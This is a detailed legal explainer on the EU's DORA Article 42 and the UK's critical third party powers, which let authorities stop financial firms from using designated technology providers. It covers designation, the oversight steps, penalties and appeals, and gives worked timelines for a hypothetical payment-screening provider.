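# Orders to suspend or end the use of critical technology providers: DORA Article 42, UK powers and dangerous AI services

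## Critical technology providers and the authorities that can stop their use

Banks, insurers and other financial firms run much of their business on outside companies' computers, software and data. A few of these companies serve so much of the sector that authorities in the European Union and the United Kingdom now designate them as critical and oversee the services they sell to it. As a last resort, the authorities can make financial firms stop using a service. In the EU, this power comes from Article 42 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. In the UK, it comes from sections that Parliament added to the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 in 2023.

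### Dependence on a few suppliers

When EU lawmakers adopted DORA, formally *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), payments, securities settlement, algorithmic trading, lending and insurance claims already ran on digital systems. Firms buy many of these systems from outside suppliers to cut costs and expand more easily. The main example is cloud computing, in which a firm uses computing power and storage in a supplier's data centres. Lawmakers wrote in the preamble that providing financial services without cloud, software and data services had become "inconceivable".

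If only one bank uses a bad supplier, the problem is limited to that bank, its customers and its supervisor. It becomes a problem for the sector when a great many firms share the supplier. The Bank of England warns in *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)* of a single point of failure that could affect many firms at once and weaken confidence in the UK financial sector.

Financial firms must report major technology incidents under DORA. They reported 3,383 in 2025, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*, and about 29% of these began with a failure at an outside provider. Two-thirds of all reported incidents caused little or no disruption. The case for special powers therefore rests on rare failures that affect many firms at once, and one year of reports provides little evidence about those. The nearest examples in the 2025 data are an outage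 of TARGET Services (the euro area's central payment and settlement systems) and the power cut across Spain and Portugal. Each led to a large number of reports, though neither began at a commercial technology supplier.

Supervisors used to have authority over banks but little or none over their suppliers. They expected each bank to control its suppliers by contract, but often it could not, because large providers sell standard services to all their customers. European Union lawmakers recorded that firms had trouble negotiating terms to fit their regulatory duties, and trouble enforcing access and audit rights even when the contract granted them. Many contracts also left a firm unable to monitor its supplier's subcontractors. A supervisor could fault each bank for the same weak contract, but had few ways to make the supplier fix it for all of them.

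In the UK, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, began monitoring this dependence in 2017. In 2021 it concluded that reliance on a few cloud and other providers could increase risks to financial stability unless regulators oversaw those providers directly, and HM Treasury (2024) traces the British regime to that conclusion. The government announced its plan in 2022 and Parliament legislated in 2023.

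Neither regime turns a technology company into a regulated financial firm. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, pointed out in *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* that designation is not the same as authorisation. A supervisor can close a bank by taking away its licence, but a cloud company has no financial licence to lose, so lawmakers had to write a separate power to stop its use. Financial firms keep full responsibility for the suppliers they choose.

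### What counts as an ICT service

DORA, a European Union regulation, applies its supplier rules to information and communication technology (ICT) services. It defines these broadly as digital and data services supplied through ICT systems to one or more internal or external users on an ongoing basis, excluding only traditional analogue telephony. Cloud hosting, subscription software and live market price feeds all qualify.

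On its face, an AI model that a bank queries over the internet meets DORA's definition of an ICT service. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*, which discusses a statement that European supervisors issued on 31 July 2026, also counts frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems) among third-party ICT services. The statement addresses financial firms and places no new duties on AI providers. The definition is harder to apply to a model that a bank downloads once and runs on its own machines. If the developer supplies nothing further, it is doubtful that anyone is providing a service "on an ongoing basis", as the definition requires, but no court has settled this interpretation.

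Unlike DORA, the UK regime covers services to financial firms generally, not only digital services. The FCA mentions technology, data and operational providers as candidates on its page about the regime.

### The EU list

Three European supervisory authorities choose the EU's critical providers (officially CTPPs). The European Banking Authority (EBA) covers banking, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) covers insurance and pensions, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) covers securities markets. They use the registers of ICT service contracts that every financial entity, meaning a firm to which DORA applies, must keep. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), in the first round the authorities collected the registers, assessed the providers together with national supervisors,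 then notified those they judged critical and gave them a chance to reply with a reasoned statement.

Article 31 of DORA contains four criteria:

- the damage that a large failure at the provider would do to the stability, continuity or quality of financial services;
- the importance of the firms that rely on it, including how many of them regulators already class as systemically important;
- how far firms depend on it, directly or through subcontractors, for critical or important functions;
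- how hard it would be to replace, given the number of competitors and the cost of moving data and workloads elsewhere.

The European Union exempts some suppliers from designation, however large they are. These are financial firms that sell ICT services to other financial firms, since supervisors already watch them, companies that mainly serve their own corporate group, providers that work in a single member state for firms active only there, and providers already under central bank oversight. A provider that the authorities have not designated may ask to be. A designated provider from outside the EU must set up a subsidiary in the EU within 12 months of designation, which gives the authorities a company there against which they can enforce a penalty.

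The authorities published their first list, of 19 companies, on 18 November 2025. It includes the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *DORA* (2025), considered the list broad because it includes managed service providers and specialist financial technology companies, but noted that some providers that arguably meet the four criteria are missing. A global outage on the day the list was published showed how much can depend on companies further down the supply chain.

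Article 31 also requires the authorities to update the list every year. No second list seems to have appeared by 20 November 2026. *Banks*, a Libnanews article published that day on the European Central Bank's supervisory plans, mentions only the first.

### The UK list

In the UK, HM Treasury, the finance ministry, decides whether to designate a provider as a critical third party (CTP). Under section 312L of the 2000 Act, it may do so only if it considers that failure or disruption of the provider's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. It must consider how material the services are to essential activities, and the number and type of firms that use them. The Treasury generally acts on a recommendation from the regulators but may designate a provider without one, according to the FCA.

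The law firm Linklaters, in *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*, put the designation process at around six months, most of it spent on evidence and on hearing from the provider and the regulators. The final legal step is quick. The Treasury adopted the Critical Third Parties (Designation) Regulations 2026 (SI 2026/777) on 8 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *HM Treasury adopted regulations designating 4 cloud service providers*, and they took effect on 13 July. Since the UK powers reach only designated providers, an authority worried about a company not yet on the list would ordinarily have to wait about six months before it could use them.

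Those regulations designated four companies: Oracle Corporation UK Limited, Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited, Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL and Google Cloud EMEA Limited. The Treasury designates a particular legal entity, not its corporate group. Oversight covers only the systemic services that each company provides to the financial sector (HM Treasury, 2026, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*).

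A second group followed on 17 November 2026. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) lists BlackRock Financial Management, Bloomberg, Bottomline Technologies, Broadridge Financial Solutions and Form3 UK, which brings the total to nine. BlackRock supplies Aladdin, a platform on which other institutions manage investments, and The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* highlights Form3's role in payments. None of the five is a general cloud company. The Treasury expects the number of designated companies to stay small, although the law sets no limit.

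No company whose main business is developing AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is among the nine. The EU list is similar. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* describes it as made up of cloud companies, data centre operators, telecoms providers and specialist financial technology firms. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also build AI models, but they are on the lists because of their cloud businesses.

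In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the UK government designate the major AI and cloud providers. The July designations addressed only the cloud part of that recommendation. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, welcomed them and, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, said "there may come a time" to consider specific AI firms.

### Who can order whom to stop

One of the three European authorities acts as Lead Overseer for each EU critical provider, depending on whether most of the provider's financial customers are in banking, insurance and pensions, or securities. The Lead Overseer can investigate, inspect premises and issue recommendations, which are requests to correct a risk. A provider that disagrees must explain why. If it gives no explanation, or a poor one, DORA requires the Lead Overseer to publish a notice of the non-compliance. The Lead Overseer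 can impose penalty payments on providers that withhold information or access, but it cannot order a provider to shut down a service.

Competent authorities, which supervise financial firms, can order those firms to stop using a provider's service after the Lead Overseer has made a recommendation and the provider has not corrected the risk. The competent authority is a national body for most firms and the European Central Bank (ECB) for the euro area's largest banks.

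In the UK, the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the FCA jointly oversee the designated providers. The Bank is responsible for payment systems, clearing houses and similar infrastructure. The PRA, which is part of the Bank, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. Unlike the Lead Overseer, the three regulators can give binding instructions directly to a provider.

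| | Order to customers: stop using it | Order to the provider: stop supplying it |
|---|---|---|
| EU | A competent authority can require a financial entity to suspend its use of a service or end the contract (DORA Article 42(6)) | No binding order under DORA; the Lead Overseer can only recommend |
| UK | A published prohibition notice can bar firms from using the provider (section 312R) | A written direction can require the provider to do something or refrain from it (section 312N); a prohibition notice can bar it from supplying firms (section 312R) |

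Suppose a provider's fraud-screening service checks card payments for 300 banks in a dozen EU countries. To stop all 300 from using it under DORA, each competent authority would have to order the banks it supervises to disconnect. Some authorities may act later than others, and some may decide not to act. Meanwhile, the provider would keep screening payments for online shops and airlines, which DORA does not cover. An instruction to the provider would need one addressee instead of 300, but it would also take the service away from every bank at once, including those with no replacement. The shops and airlines might still keep the service, because a financial regulator's interest in the provider is limited to the financial sector.

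Under DORA, a suspension order requires a financial entity to stop using a service until the provider has dealt with the risk. The contract stays in force, and the firm can then resume using the service. A termination order requires the firm to end the contract, after which it has to recover its data and either find another supplier or do the work itself. Either order can cover some or all of the provider's services to the firm. In the example, a competent authority could order banks to suspend their use of the fraud screening but let them keep their records with the same company.

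### Why a stop order is itself a disruption

Authorities designate a provider because disruption to its services would do harm, and an order to stop using those services is itself a disruption. Under the EU criteria, the harder a provider is to replace, the stronger the case for designating it. Its customers will also need longer to comply with an order to stop using it.

A planned suspension has advantages over an accidental outage, because the authority can choose the date, limit the order to one service and warn the firms. But an outage normally ends once engineers have found the fault, often within hours, while a suspension lasts until the provider corrects the risk. A bank's backup arrangements may therefore cover an afternoon's outage but not a three-month suspension. The ECB appears to have doubts about this too. Libnanews reported that the ECB's priorities for 2027–29 include a review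 of whether banks could maintain or restore critical functions if a cloud supplier could no longer provide them.

A notice period eases the disruption, but firms stay exposed to the original danger until it ends. A year's notice may add very little harm if the danger develops slowly, as with poor risk management at a data centre company. But if the service is already doing damage, even a month of continued use could do more harm than stopping immediately.

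## Issuing an order under DORA Article 42, step by step

Under Article 42 of DORA, a competent authority can order a bank to stop using a critical provider only if the Lead Overseer has already found a risk at the provider and recommended a correction. Before issuing the order, the competent authority must also conclude that the bank has not adequately addressed that risk on its own side, and warn the bank that an order may follow.

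Consider again the hypothetical provider that screens card payments for 300 banks. Suppose one of its subcontractors, based outside the EU, holds the only keys to the encrypted payment records and has poor control over who can use them.

### Examining the provider

The Lead Overseer works with a joint examination team of staff from the European authorities and from the supervisors of the provider's customers. The team can ask the provider for documents. It can also open an investigation and copy records, summon the provider's representatives to explain them, and request records of telephone and data traffic. In an inspection, the team can enter offices and data centres, and seal premises or records for as long as the inspection requires. It normally gives reasonable notice, but it may come unannounced in an emergency or if a warning would make the inspection useless.

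The customers' supervisors should hear of an investigation or inspection at least three weeks before it starts, or as soon as possible if it is urgent, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Guidelines on the oversight cooperation and information exchange* (2024).

DORA sets no limit on how long an examination may take, but the Lead Overseer has three months to adopt its recommendations once an investigation or inspection is complete. According to *Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* (2025), a guide by the European Supervisory Authorities to their oversight work, the inspection team shares its report with the provider for verification, then discusses the main findings, preliminary recommendations and possible deadlines at a closing meeting. The provider will therefore know most of the criticism before the formal exchange begins.

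### The draft and the provider's 30 days

A recommendation can concern almost anything that affects how safely the provider serves financial firms. DORA mentions security measures such as patches and encryption, the terms on which the provider sells its services, and subcontracting. The Lead Overseer can also recommend better ways for customers to move their data and applications elsewhere. If the provider followed such a recommendation, a later exit order would be easier to carry out.

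The Lead Overseer has a narrower power to oppose new subcontracts. It can recommend against one only if the subcontractor is outside the EU, the work supports a critical or important function of a financial firm, and the arrangement poses a clear and serious risk to financial firms or to the EU's financial stability. In the example, the subcontract already exists, so the Lead Overseer would more likely recommend that the provider take back the keys or let each bank hold its own.

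Before adopting the text, the Lead Overseer consults the Oversight Forum, a committee of the heads of the three European authorities and senior national supervisors. It also gives the provider 30 calendar days to comment, but only on the expected effect on customers outside DORA and on ways to reduce the risks. The fraud-screening company could show that moving the keys would interrupt its service to online shops and airlines, and propose moving them in stages. If it thinks the inspectors misunderstood its systems, it can object when it checks their report, or later when it answers the final recommendation.

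Once the Lead Overseer adopts a recommendation, it immediately sends it to the provider and to the competent authorities of the provider's customers, but does not publish it. In each recommendation, the Lead Overseer indicates the result it wants and the time for achieving it. The European Supervisory Authorities suggest three to six months for short-term actions and up to one or two years for more complex ones.

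### The provider's 60 days to accept or explain

After receiving the recommendation, the provider has 60 calendar days to say that it will follow it or explain why it will not. If it accepts, the Lead Overseer asks for a remediation plan and can request progress reports. If it refuses but gives a sufficient explanation, the Lead Overseer closes the matter or amends the recommendation. DORA sets no deadline for judging the explanation.

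If the provider does not respond or gives an inadequate explanation, the Lead Overseer publishes a notice that names the provider and describes the type and nature of the non-compliance. The Lead Overseer may withhold the notice if publication would cause disproportionate damage to the parties or could seriously endanger financial markets or financial stability. This exception could matter a great deal for a provider on which hundreds of banks depend, because news of a serious, unrepaired weakness might worry the banks' customers and show attackers where to look.

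A provider can apparently avoid this publicity by accepting a recommendation and then failing to carry it out, because Article 42(2), which requires the notice, does not mention that case. The provider's customers could still receive orders, since Article 42(6) depends on whether the risk remains. Under the 2024 guidelines, if a provider has not adequately implemented a recommendation, the Lead Overseer should assess how serious the failure is, how long it has lasted and whether it was intentional, and share the assessment with the competent authorities.

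### What the daily penalties enforce

The Lead Overseer's penalty payments might look like the obvious answer to a refusal, but they do not cover recommendations.

| What the Lead Overseer wants | If the provider refuses |
|---|---|
| Information, by simple request | No penalty, although any answer must be correct |
| Information, by formal decision | Daily penalty |
| Cooperation with an investigation or inspection | Daily penalty; for an inspection, also a warning that customers may have to end their contracts |
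| A report on what the provider has done about a recommendation | Daily penalty |
| The correction itself | Public naming if the provider gives no sufficient explanation, and possible orders to its customers |

The daily penalty can reach 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover in the previous business year. It runs until the provider complies, for at most six months. A provider with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, or €100 million a day, could owe up to €1 million a day, or about €182 million over six months, which is about 0.5% of its annual turnover. Before imposing the penalty, the Lead Overseer must wait at least 30 calendar days after notifying the provider of the original measure, and must hear the provider. It must then publish the penalty unless publication would cause serious harm.

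The Lead Overseer can therefore penalise a provider for withholding information, but not for failing to fix the problem. In the example, the company would risk a penalty for hiding its subcontract. If it handed over the contract, admitted the inspectors and truthfully reported that it had changed nothing, it would seem to have met every obligation that the penalty enforces. Any further pressure would have to come from bad publicity and the risk of losing its financial customers.

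### Warning the firms

Competent authorities must tell the firms they supervise about the risks identified in a recommendation. DORA sets no deadline for this and does not require them to wait for the provider's reply. The firms must then take those risks into account in their own risk management. A bank in the example might start holding its own keys, remove customer names from the records it sends, or arrange a second screening service.

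Under Article 42(4), the authority then notifies a firm of a possible order, but only if it considers that the firm has ignored the risk or not done enough about it. Two banks with the same provider could therefore face different outcomes. A bank that already holds its own keys may have removed the risk for itself, even if the provider has rejected the recommendation.

Under the guidelines, a competent authority should tell the Lead Overseer before it sends a firm this notification. The Lead Overseer then has ten working days to assess how a suspension or termination might affect the provider, and should act as quickly as possible if the authority plans an urgent decision. The authority should consider the assessment when it decides whether to send the notification, but the assessment does not bind it. The guidelines are not strictly binding either, but competent authorities must make every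 effort to comply with them, and must say so and give reasons if they do not.

The notification warns the firm of a possible decision "within 60 calendar days" of receiving it if the firm has not made appropriate contractual arrangements. This could mean that the firm has 60 days to renegotiate before any order, or that the authority can issue an order at any time within those 60 days, such as on day 20. The second reading seems closer to the grammar, since the time limit is attached to the decision and not to the firm's arrangements. It also fits better with the guidelines' mention of urgent decisions. Still, an authority that acted before the firm had a real chance to respond would risk losing an appeal.

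If the screening company refuses to change its standard terms to let banks hold their own keys, a bank's best defence against an order may be a contract with another provider for part of the work. Article 42 has no exception for a firm that tried to negotiate and failed.

### Weighing the decision

The competent authority may also consult the national cybersecurity authority responsible for the provider under Directive (EU) 2022/2555, the EU's general cybersecurity law, known as NIS2. Consultation is voluntary. DORA describes the order itself as a measure of last resort, and Article 42(8) contains the matters that the authority must consider:

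- the type and size of the risk that the provider has not addressed, and how grave the non-compliance is and how long it has lasted;
- whether it has revealed serious weaknesses in the provider's procedures, risk management or internal controls;
- whether it facilitated or caused a financial crime;
- whether the provider acted intentionally or negligently;
- whether stopping the service would threaten the continuity of the financial firm's business, despite the firm's efforts to avoid disruption;
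- the opinion of the cybersecurity authority, if the competent authority asked for one.

Most of these criteria concern the provider's conduct, although the order applies to its customers. The continuity criterion is the main protection for those customers, but it also weakens the threat of an order against the providers that are hardest for firms to replace. If a bank cannot process card payments safely without the screening service, the authority may reasonably decide to let the bank keep using it, even if the provider has deliberately ignored a serious risk. DORA assigns no weights to the criteria, so two authorities could apply them properly and still disagree.

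The same paragraph places this weighing after the authorities receive the provider's reports on the steps it has taken. This usually makes sense, since an authority should know whether the provider has fixed the problem. But a provider might delay its report. On a strict reading, the competent authority would then have to wait while the Lead Overseer used daily penalties to compel the provider to submit it. On a looser reading, the authority must use the reports if it has them, and can otherwise decide on the available evidence. The looser reading seems better because it prevents a provider from blocking an order by withholding a report.

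### Suspension, termination and the time to adjust

The authority also has to choose how much of the service to stop. In the example, a partial suspension could stop banks from sending new records that identify the cardholder while leaving the rest of the screening in place. A partial termination could end only the part of the contract under which the provider stores old payment records. The last-resort condition gives the authority good reason to choose the smallest measure that deals with the risk.

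The authority can order termination only "where necessary". Suspension is milder but has no maximum length, and the firm has little influence over when the provider corrects the risk. If the provider thinks the recommendation is wrong and will never follow it, a bank ordered to suspend its use of the service could wait for years. Termination would at least let the bank stop planning to resume using the service.

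Competent authorities must give firms the time they need to adjust their contracts and carry out their exit plans without harming their digital resilience. DORA sets no minimum or maximum for this period.

The order binds only the financial firm, so a bank that kept using the service would breach it, but the provider would not. The bank's supervisor could then use the sanctions that national law must provide under Article 50. These include orders to stop the conduct, financial measures and public statements naming the firm. Subject to national law, the supervisor can also act against the managers responsible.

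The provider's one duty under DORA at this stage is to cooperate fully with the firms affected by an order, for example by helping them retrieve their data. The daily penalties do not apply to this duty, because they cover only information requests, examinations and reports. If a provider was slow to return a bank's records, the bank would probably have to rely on its contract.

### Which authority decides for which firm

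Article 46 of DORA covers 17 groups of financial firms and uses the law of each group's sector to identify its competent authority. Insurers, payment institutions, investment firms, fund managers and trading venues have their own competent authorities, which in some countries are separate bodies. A company with licences for banking, investment services and payments may be supervised by more than one authority.

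In the example of the 300 banks, the ECB could take the same approach to all the euro-area banks that EU law classifies as significant. National authorities would decide for the smaller banks and for all banks in EU countries outside the euro area's supervisory system.

Article 33(5) of DORA might limit all these authorities' freedom to act. Once the Lead Overseer has adopted its annual oversight plan and notified the provider, competent authorities may take measures "concerning" the provider only in agreement with the Lead Overseer. An order that makes 300 customers leave a provider concerns that provider in the ordinary sense of the word. On this reading, the Lead Overseer could veto every Article 42 order.

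The preamble suggests a narrower purpose. Under Recital 93, printed alongside the article in the European Union's *Article 42 Follow-up by competent authorities* (2022), national authorities should avoid duplicating the Lead Overseer's monitoring of the provider, but they should also agree any measures with the Lead Overseer in advance. The 2024 guidelines fit the narrower reading better, since a non-binding assessment would have little point if the Lead Overseer's consent were compulsory. But the guidelines cannot change the regulation, and a provider could still argue that an order issued without agreement was unlawful. A cautious authority would get the agreement in writing first.

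If the Lead Overseer sees that several competent authorities are treating the same provider differently, it should tell them. After consulting the Oversight Forum, it can also send them a non-binding, non-public opinion if the provider has refused a recommendation because it prefers a different approach, the refusal could harm many financial firms or a significant part of the sector, and warnings by individual authorities have not produced a consistent response.

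Disputes between a competent authority and the Lead Overseer also go to the Oversight Forum, which gives its views to help them agree on a solution. Article 42 does not let the Lead Overseer replace a national decision with its own, so a bank in one country might have to suspend the screening service while a competitor across the border kept using it. The guidelines warn of such an "unlevel playing field". If the risk were confined to each bank's own data, a partial withdrawal would be unfair to the bank that had to suspend the service but still useful. It would protect much less if a flaw let an attacker reach all 300 banks through the provider's central system.

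### When a provider opposes an inspection

Refusing an inspection can also lead to termination orders. Under Article 39(7), if a critical provider opposes an inspection, the Lead Overseer must inform it of the consequences, including that competent authorities may require its customers to end their contracts with it. The guidelines also treat unjustified conditions as opposition, so a provider cannot avoid the rule by admitting the inspectors but keeping them out of the relevant building. The Lead Overseer should also tell the customers' supervisors about the opposition.

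It is unclear whether the authorities could then skip the ordinary procedure. Article 39(7) mentions termination as a consequence but does not give anyone the power to order it. That power is in Article 42(6), which requires the earlier notification to the firm about risks identified in a recommendation. The safer reading is that the Lead Overseer would still have to issue a recommendation, based on whatever evidence it had. A supervisor that wanted to act quickly might treat opposition as a separate ground for termination, but it would have no written rules on notice or the criteria to apply.

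The daily penalty is clearer and may be more practical, since it applies directly to a provider that refuses an inspection. Termination would punish customers for the provider's refusal, but it might become necessary if the provider accepted six months of penalties and still kept the inspectors out.

An inspection outside the EU requires the provider's consent. The Lead Overseer must also notify the authority of the country concerned, and that authority must not object. Article 36 gives the provider the right to withhold consent, so a refusal probably does not count as opposition under Article 39(7). If the provider refuses, the Lead Overseer works from the documents and facts it has, records what it could not check, and takes this into account in its recommendations, so the missing inspection may still count against the provider.

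### Providers without an EU subsidiary

Article 31(12) can also stop firms from using a provider, without any recommendation or order. It bars them from using a provider that has missed the 12-month deadline for setting up an EU subsidiary. Firms that kept using the provider would be in breach, and their supervisors could order them to stop under the general powers in Article 50. Article 31(12) provides no adjustment period after the 12 months, so a firm would have to prepare its exit before it knew whether the provider would comply.

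Few of the first 19 designated companies were likely to have trouble meeting the requirement for an EU subsidiary. The official list includes Amazon Web Services EMEA Sarl, which is itself an EU company, and the American companies Bloomberg L.P. and Fidelity National Information Services, Inc. The American companies need an EU subsidiary, but large international groups often have one already. It would be odd to make a company set up a second subsidiary when its existing one served the purpose, although a very literal reading of Article 31(12) might seem to require one created after designation.

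ESMA and the other two authorities announced the designations on 18 November 2025. If that was also the legal date of designation, the 12 months ended on 18 November 2026. No report has emerged of a provider missing the deadline or of firms having to stop using one. A breach could have stayed private for a few days or weeks, but if firms had been forced to leave a data supplier as widely used as Bloomberg, that would have been hard to hide.

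An EU subsidiary may still be unable to answer the overseers' questions, so the authorities say in their guide that they expect it to have knowledgeable staff, managers with the authority to commit the provider, access to money for fees and penalties, and enough office space for an on-site inspection. These expectations have no legal force of their own, and a supervisor probably could not invoke Article 31(12) against a subsidiary that existed but was poorly staffed.

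Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could remain limited even though some EU subsidiaries are on the list. The rules on inspections abroad support this concern. If the engineers who control a system work in the United States, the European subsidiary may be able to supply documents and pay penalties but not change the system.

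### Appeals

Providers can challenge the Lead Overseer's formal decisions to demand information, open an investigation or carry out an inspection. A challenge to an information demand goes first to the Board of Appeal that the three European authorities share, and the Court of Justice of the European Union can review all these decisions. Before the Lead Overseer imposes a daily penalty, the provider has the right to see the file, except for confidential material, and to comment on the findings.

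DORA provides no comparable appeal against a recommendation. This is consistent with recommendations being non-binding, and a provider that disagrees can explain why it will not comply. But a recommendation can lead to the provider being publicly named and losing customers, so it may do more commercial damage than a binding demand for documents. A court might eventually have to decide whether these effects make the recommendation or the public notice open to challenge.

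The financial firm has a clearer right of appeal. Article 42(6) refers to Article 50, which requires member states to ensure that remedial measures are properly reasoned and open to appeal. A firm that received an order from a national authority would appeal under that country's procedure. A bank under ECB supervision would challenge the decision at EU level, because national courts cannot annul the act of an EU institution. Neither Article 42 nor Article 50 settles whether the firm must obey the order while its appeal is pending, so that will depend on the court's procedural rules.

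The provider has the most to lose from a large set of orders, but none of them is addressed to it. Whether it could appeal would depend on the rules about who may bring a case. In the example, it might have to argue before courts in a dozen countries, which could reach different conclusions about the same encryption keys.

### The record so far

No recommendation, public naming or Article 42 order has become known since the first designations in November 2025. The authorities do not publish recommendations, so some may exist. An order to a single firm could also remain private, since DORA's publication rule covers administrative penalties and a suspension might not count as one. A public naming would be much harder to miss.

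The procedure may not have gone very far, judging by the pace of the first examinations. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* dates the start of operational oversight to 2026, with about 30 supervisors. That is a small team for 19 large companies, even with help from national staff. All 19 have come under audit since their designation, according to Alliancy's *Un an après l'application effective de DORA*, a French report on the first year of oversight.

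Alliancy's account of the telecoms company Orange gives the most detail. The audit of Orange has lasted a year, and the company does not expect the result before February 2027. Séverine Zerbib, a legal director at Orange Business, said it had taken this long because the auditors needed to understand the company. They examined the whole of Orange, not only her division, which serves business customers. Work on governance, internal processes and the tracing of faults had reduced about 30 points of concern to nine. These were probably preliminary findings and not adopted recommendations, since the audit has no result yet. Zerbib hoped later audits could take three to five months. The authorities have renewed Orange's designation for 2027.

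The reduction from 30 points to nine is modest evidence that oversight can lead to repairs without a formal recommendation. The figures come from the company under examination, and they do not show how serious the nine remaining points are. A speaker from a large cloud provider similarly described the change as "more evolutionary than revolutionary" in Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), because the firm had prepared for several years. Neither company was refusing a correction, so their experience cannot show how the authorities would treat a company that refused.

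The July 2026 statement on frontier AI that Mondaq discussed is not a recommendation to any provider, so it did not start the 60-day period for a provider to accept a recommendation or explain why it will not.

Oversight will have run for two full years by the end of 2027, according to Mondaq's *ESMA Published Its Work Programme For 2027*. That year, the European Commission will ask the three authorities for advice on a review of DORA, including the criteria for designating critical providers.

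## Counting the days from a finding to an EU order

If the provider and the authorities took the maximum time the rules allow, about 238 days would pass between the end of an examination and an Article 42 order. An examination that ended on 1 January could lead to an order in late August. The bank would then get more time to adjust its contracts and leave the service.

### The ordinary timetable

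If the hypothetical provider that screens card payments for 300 banks refused to take its encryption keys back from the subcontractor, the count for one of those banks would run as follows.

| Stage | Days | Running total | Type of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Lead Overseer adopts its recommendation | About 90 | 90 | Maximum of three months, which has to include the provider's 30 days to comment on the draft |
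| The provider answers | 60 | 150 | Maximum; it can answer on the first day |
| The Lead Overseer passes the answer to the bank's supervisor | About 14 | 164 | Maximum of ten working days |
| The Lead Overseer assesses how an order would affect the provider | About 14 | 178 | Maximum of ten working days, or less if the case is urgent |
| The supervisor notifies the bank and then decides | 60 | 238 | Waiting period or maximum, depending on how one reads Article 42(4) |

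The two periods of ten working days come from the European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Guidelines on the oversight cooperation and information exchange between the ESAs* (2024), and the other limits come from DORA. DORA itself requires the Lead Overseer to pass on the provider's answer "immediately". If it did so on the same day, the total would fall to 224 days.

The total can also exceed 238 days, because some decisions have no time limit. The Lead Overseer has no deadline for assessing the provider's reasons for refusing, and then has ten working days to share its conclusion. A supervisor that waited for that conclusion would reach about day 252, plus the time the assessment took. Consulting the cybersecurity authority, or getting the Lead Overseer's agreement to the order, could add more time.

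The count also leaves out the examination. The audit of Orange has lasted a year, and if an examination took that long, about 600 days would pass between its start and an order.

Each bank's final 60 days begin when it receives its notification. If a dozen authorities notified 300 banks on different dates, the danger to the sector as a whole would last until the slowest authority had acted.

### When the provider accepts but does not deliver

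A provider that accepts a recommendation gets time to carry it out. If it used all the time the European Supervisory Authorities suggest in their guide and still failed, the order would come much later.

| Time allowed for the repair | Days from the end of the examination to an order |
|---|---|
| 3 months | About 328 |
| 6 months | About 418 |
| 1 year | About 603 |
| 2 years | About 968 |

These totals assume that the repair period begins when the provider accepts the recommendation. If it begins when the provider receives the recommendation, each total falls by up to 60 days. The rest of the count stays the same, because the Lead Overseer would pass on the provider's acceptance during the repair but would then need up to ten working days to pass on the final report.

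A supervisor does not always have to wait for the repair deadline. The Lead Overseer can ask for interim progress reports. If the fraud-screening company had not chosen a new place for the keys four months into a six-month repair, its failure would already be fairly clear. But while a provider is on schedule, an order to stop using it would be hard to defend as a last resort.

### Two readings of the final 60 days

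The 60 days in Article 42(4) could be either a waiting period for the bank or a time limit for the supervisor's decision.

The main argument for a waiting period is fairness. The decision depends on whether the bank has suitable arrangements, and a supervisor can hardly know this on the second day, when the bank may have only just called the provider. The provider also gets 60 days to answer a non-binding recommendation, so it would be strange to give less time to a bank that faces a binding order.

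The grammar and the guidelines' mention of urgent decisions suggest that a decision can be made at any time. If a 60-day wait always followed the Lead Overseer's assessment, cutting that assessment from 14 days to one would shorten the total only from 74 days to 61, which would help little in an emergency.

However, a time limit has a drawback for supervisors. If they must decide within 60 days, a supervisor that lets a bank negotiate until day 61 might have to notify the bank again. DORA does not say what happens if the supervisor misses the deadline.

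No day satisfies both readings, because one allows a decision only after the 60 days and the other only during them. A cautious supervisor could send a second notification when the first 60 days end and decide soon afterwards. This would give the bank its full 60 days and put the decision within 60 days of the second notification.

Even if the supervisor can decide at any time, it needs a good reason to decide early. It could justify deciding on day 5 if the bank had already said it would change nothing, or if waiting would expose customers to an attack in progress.

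### The shortest lawful case

Suppose attackers have begun to use the subcontractor's keys, and the Lead Overseer learns this from documents the provider has sent. It would not necessarily need an inspection first, because DORA does not require one before a recommendation, and the authorities' guide lists document analysis and regular monitoring among the examinations that can lead to a recommendation. The Lead Overseer could therefore draft its recommendation at once, and the count can start on the day it sends the draft to the provider.

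The provider then has 30 days to comment on the draft. It can reply sooner, but the Lead Overseer would take a legal risk by requiring it to. DORA lets the Lead Overseer inspect without notice in an emergency, but has no similar exception for the 30-day comment period or the 60 days in which the provider must answer the final recommendation. Because lawmakers wrote an emergency exception for inspections, a court would probably not add one for these periods.

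#### Waiting for the provider's answer

Article 42(4) does not require the supervisor to wait for the provider's answer before notifying a bank. The condition is that the bank has not dealt with the risk, and the supervisor learns about that risk as soon as the Lead Overseer adopts the recommendation. The bank's 60 days and the provider's 60 days can therefore run at the same time. The authorities' guide describes warnings to firms as following an inadequate refusal, but it has no legal effect.

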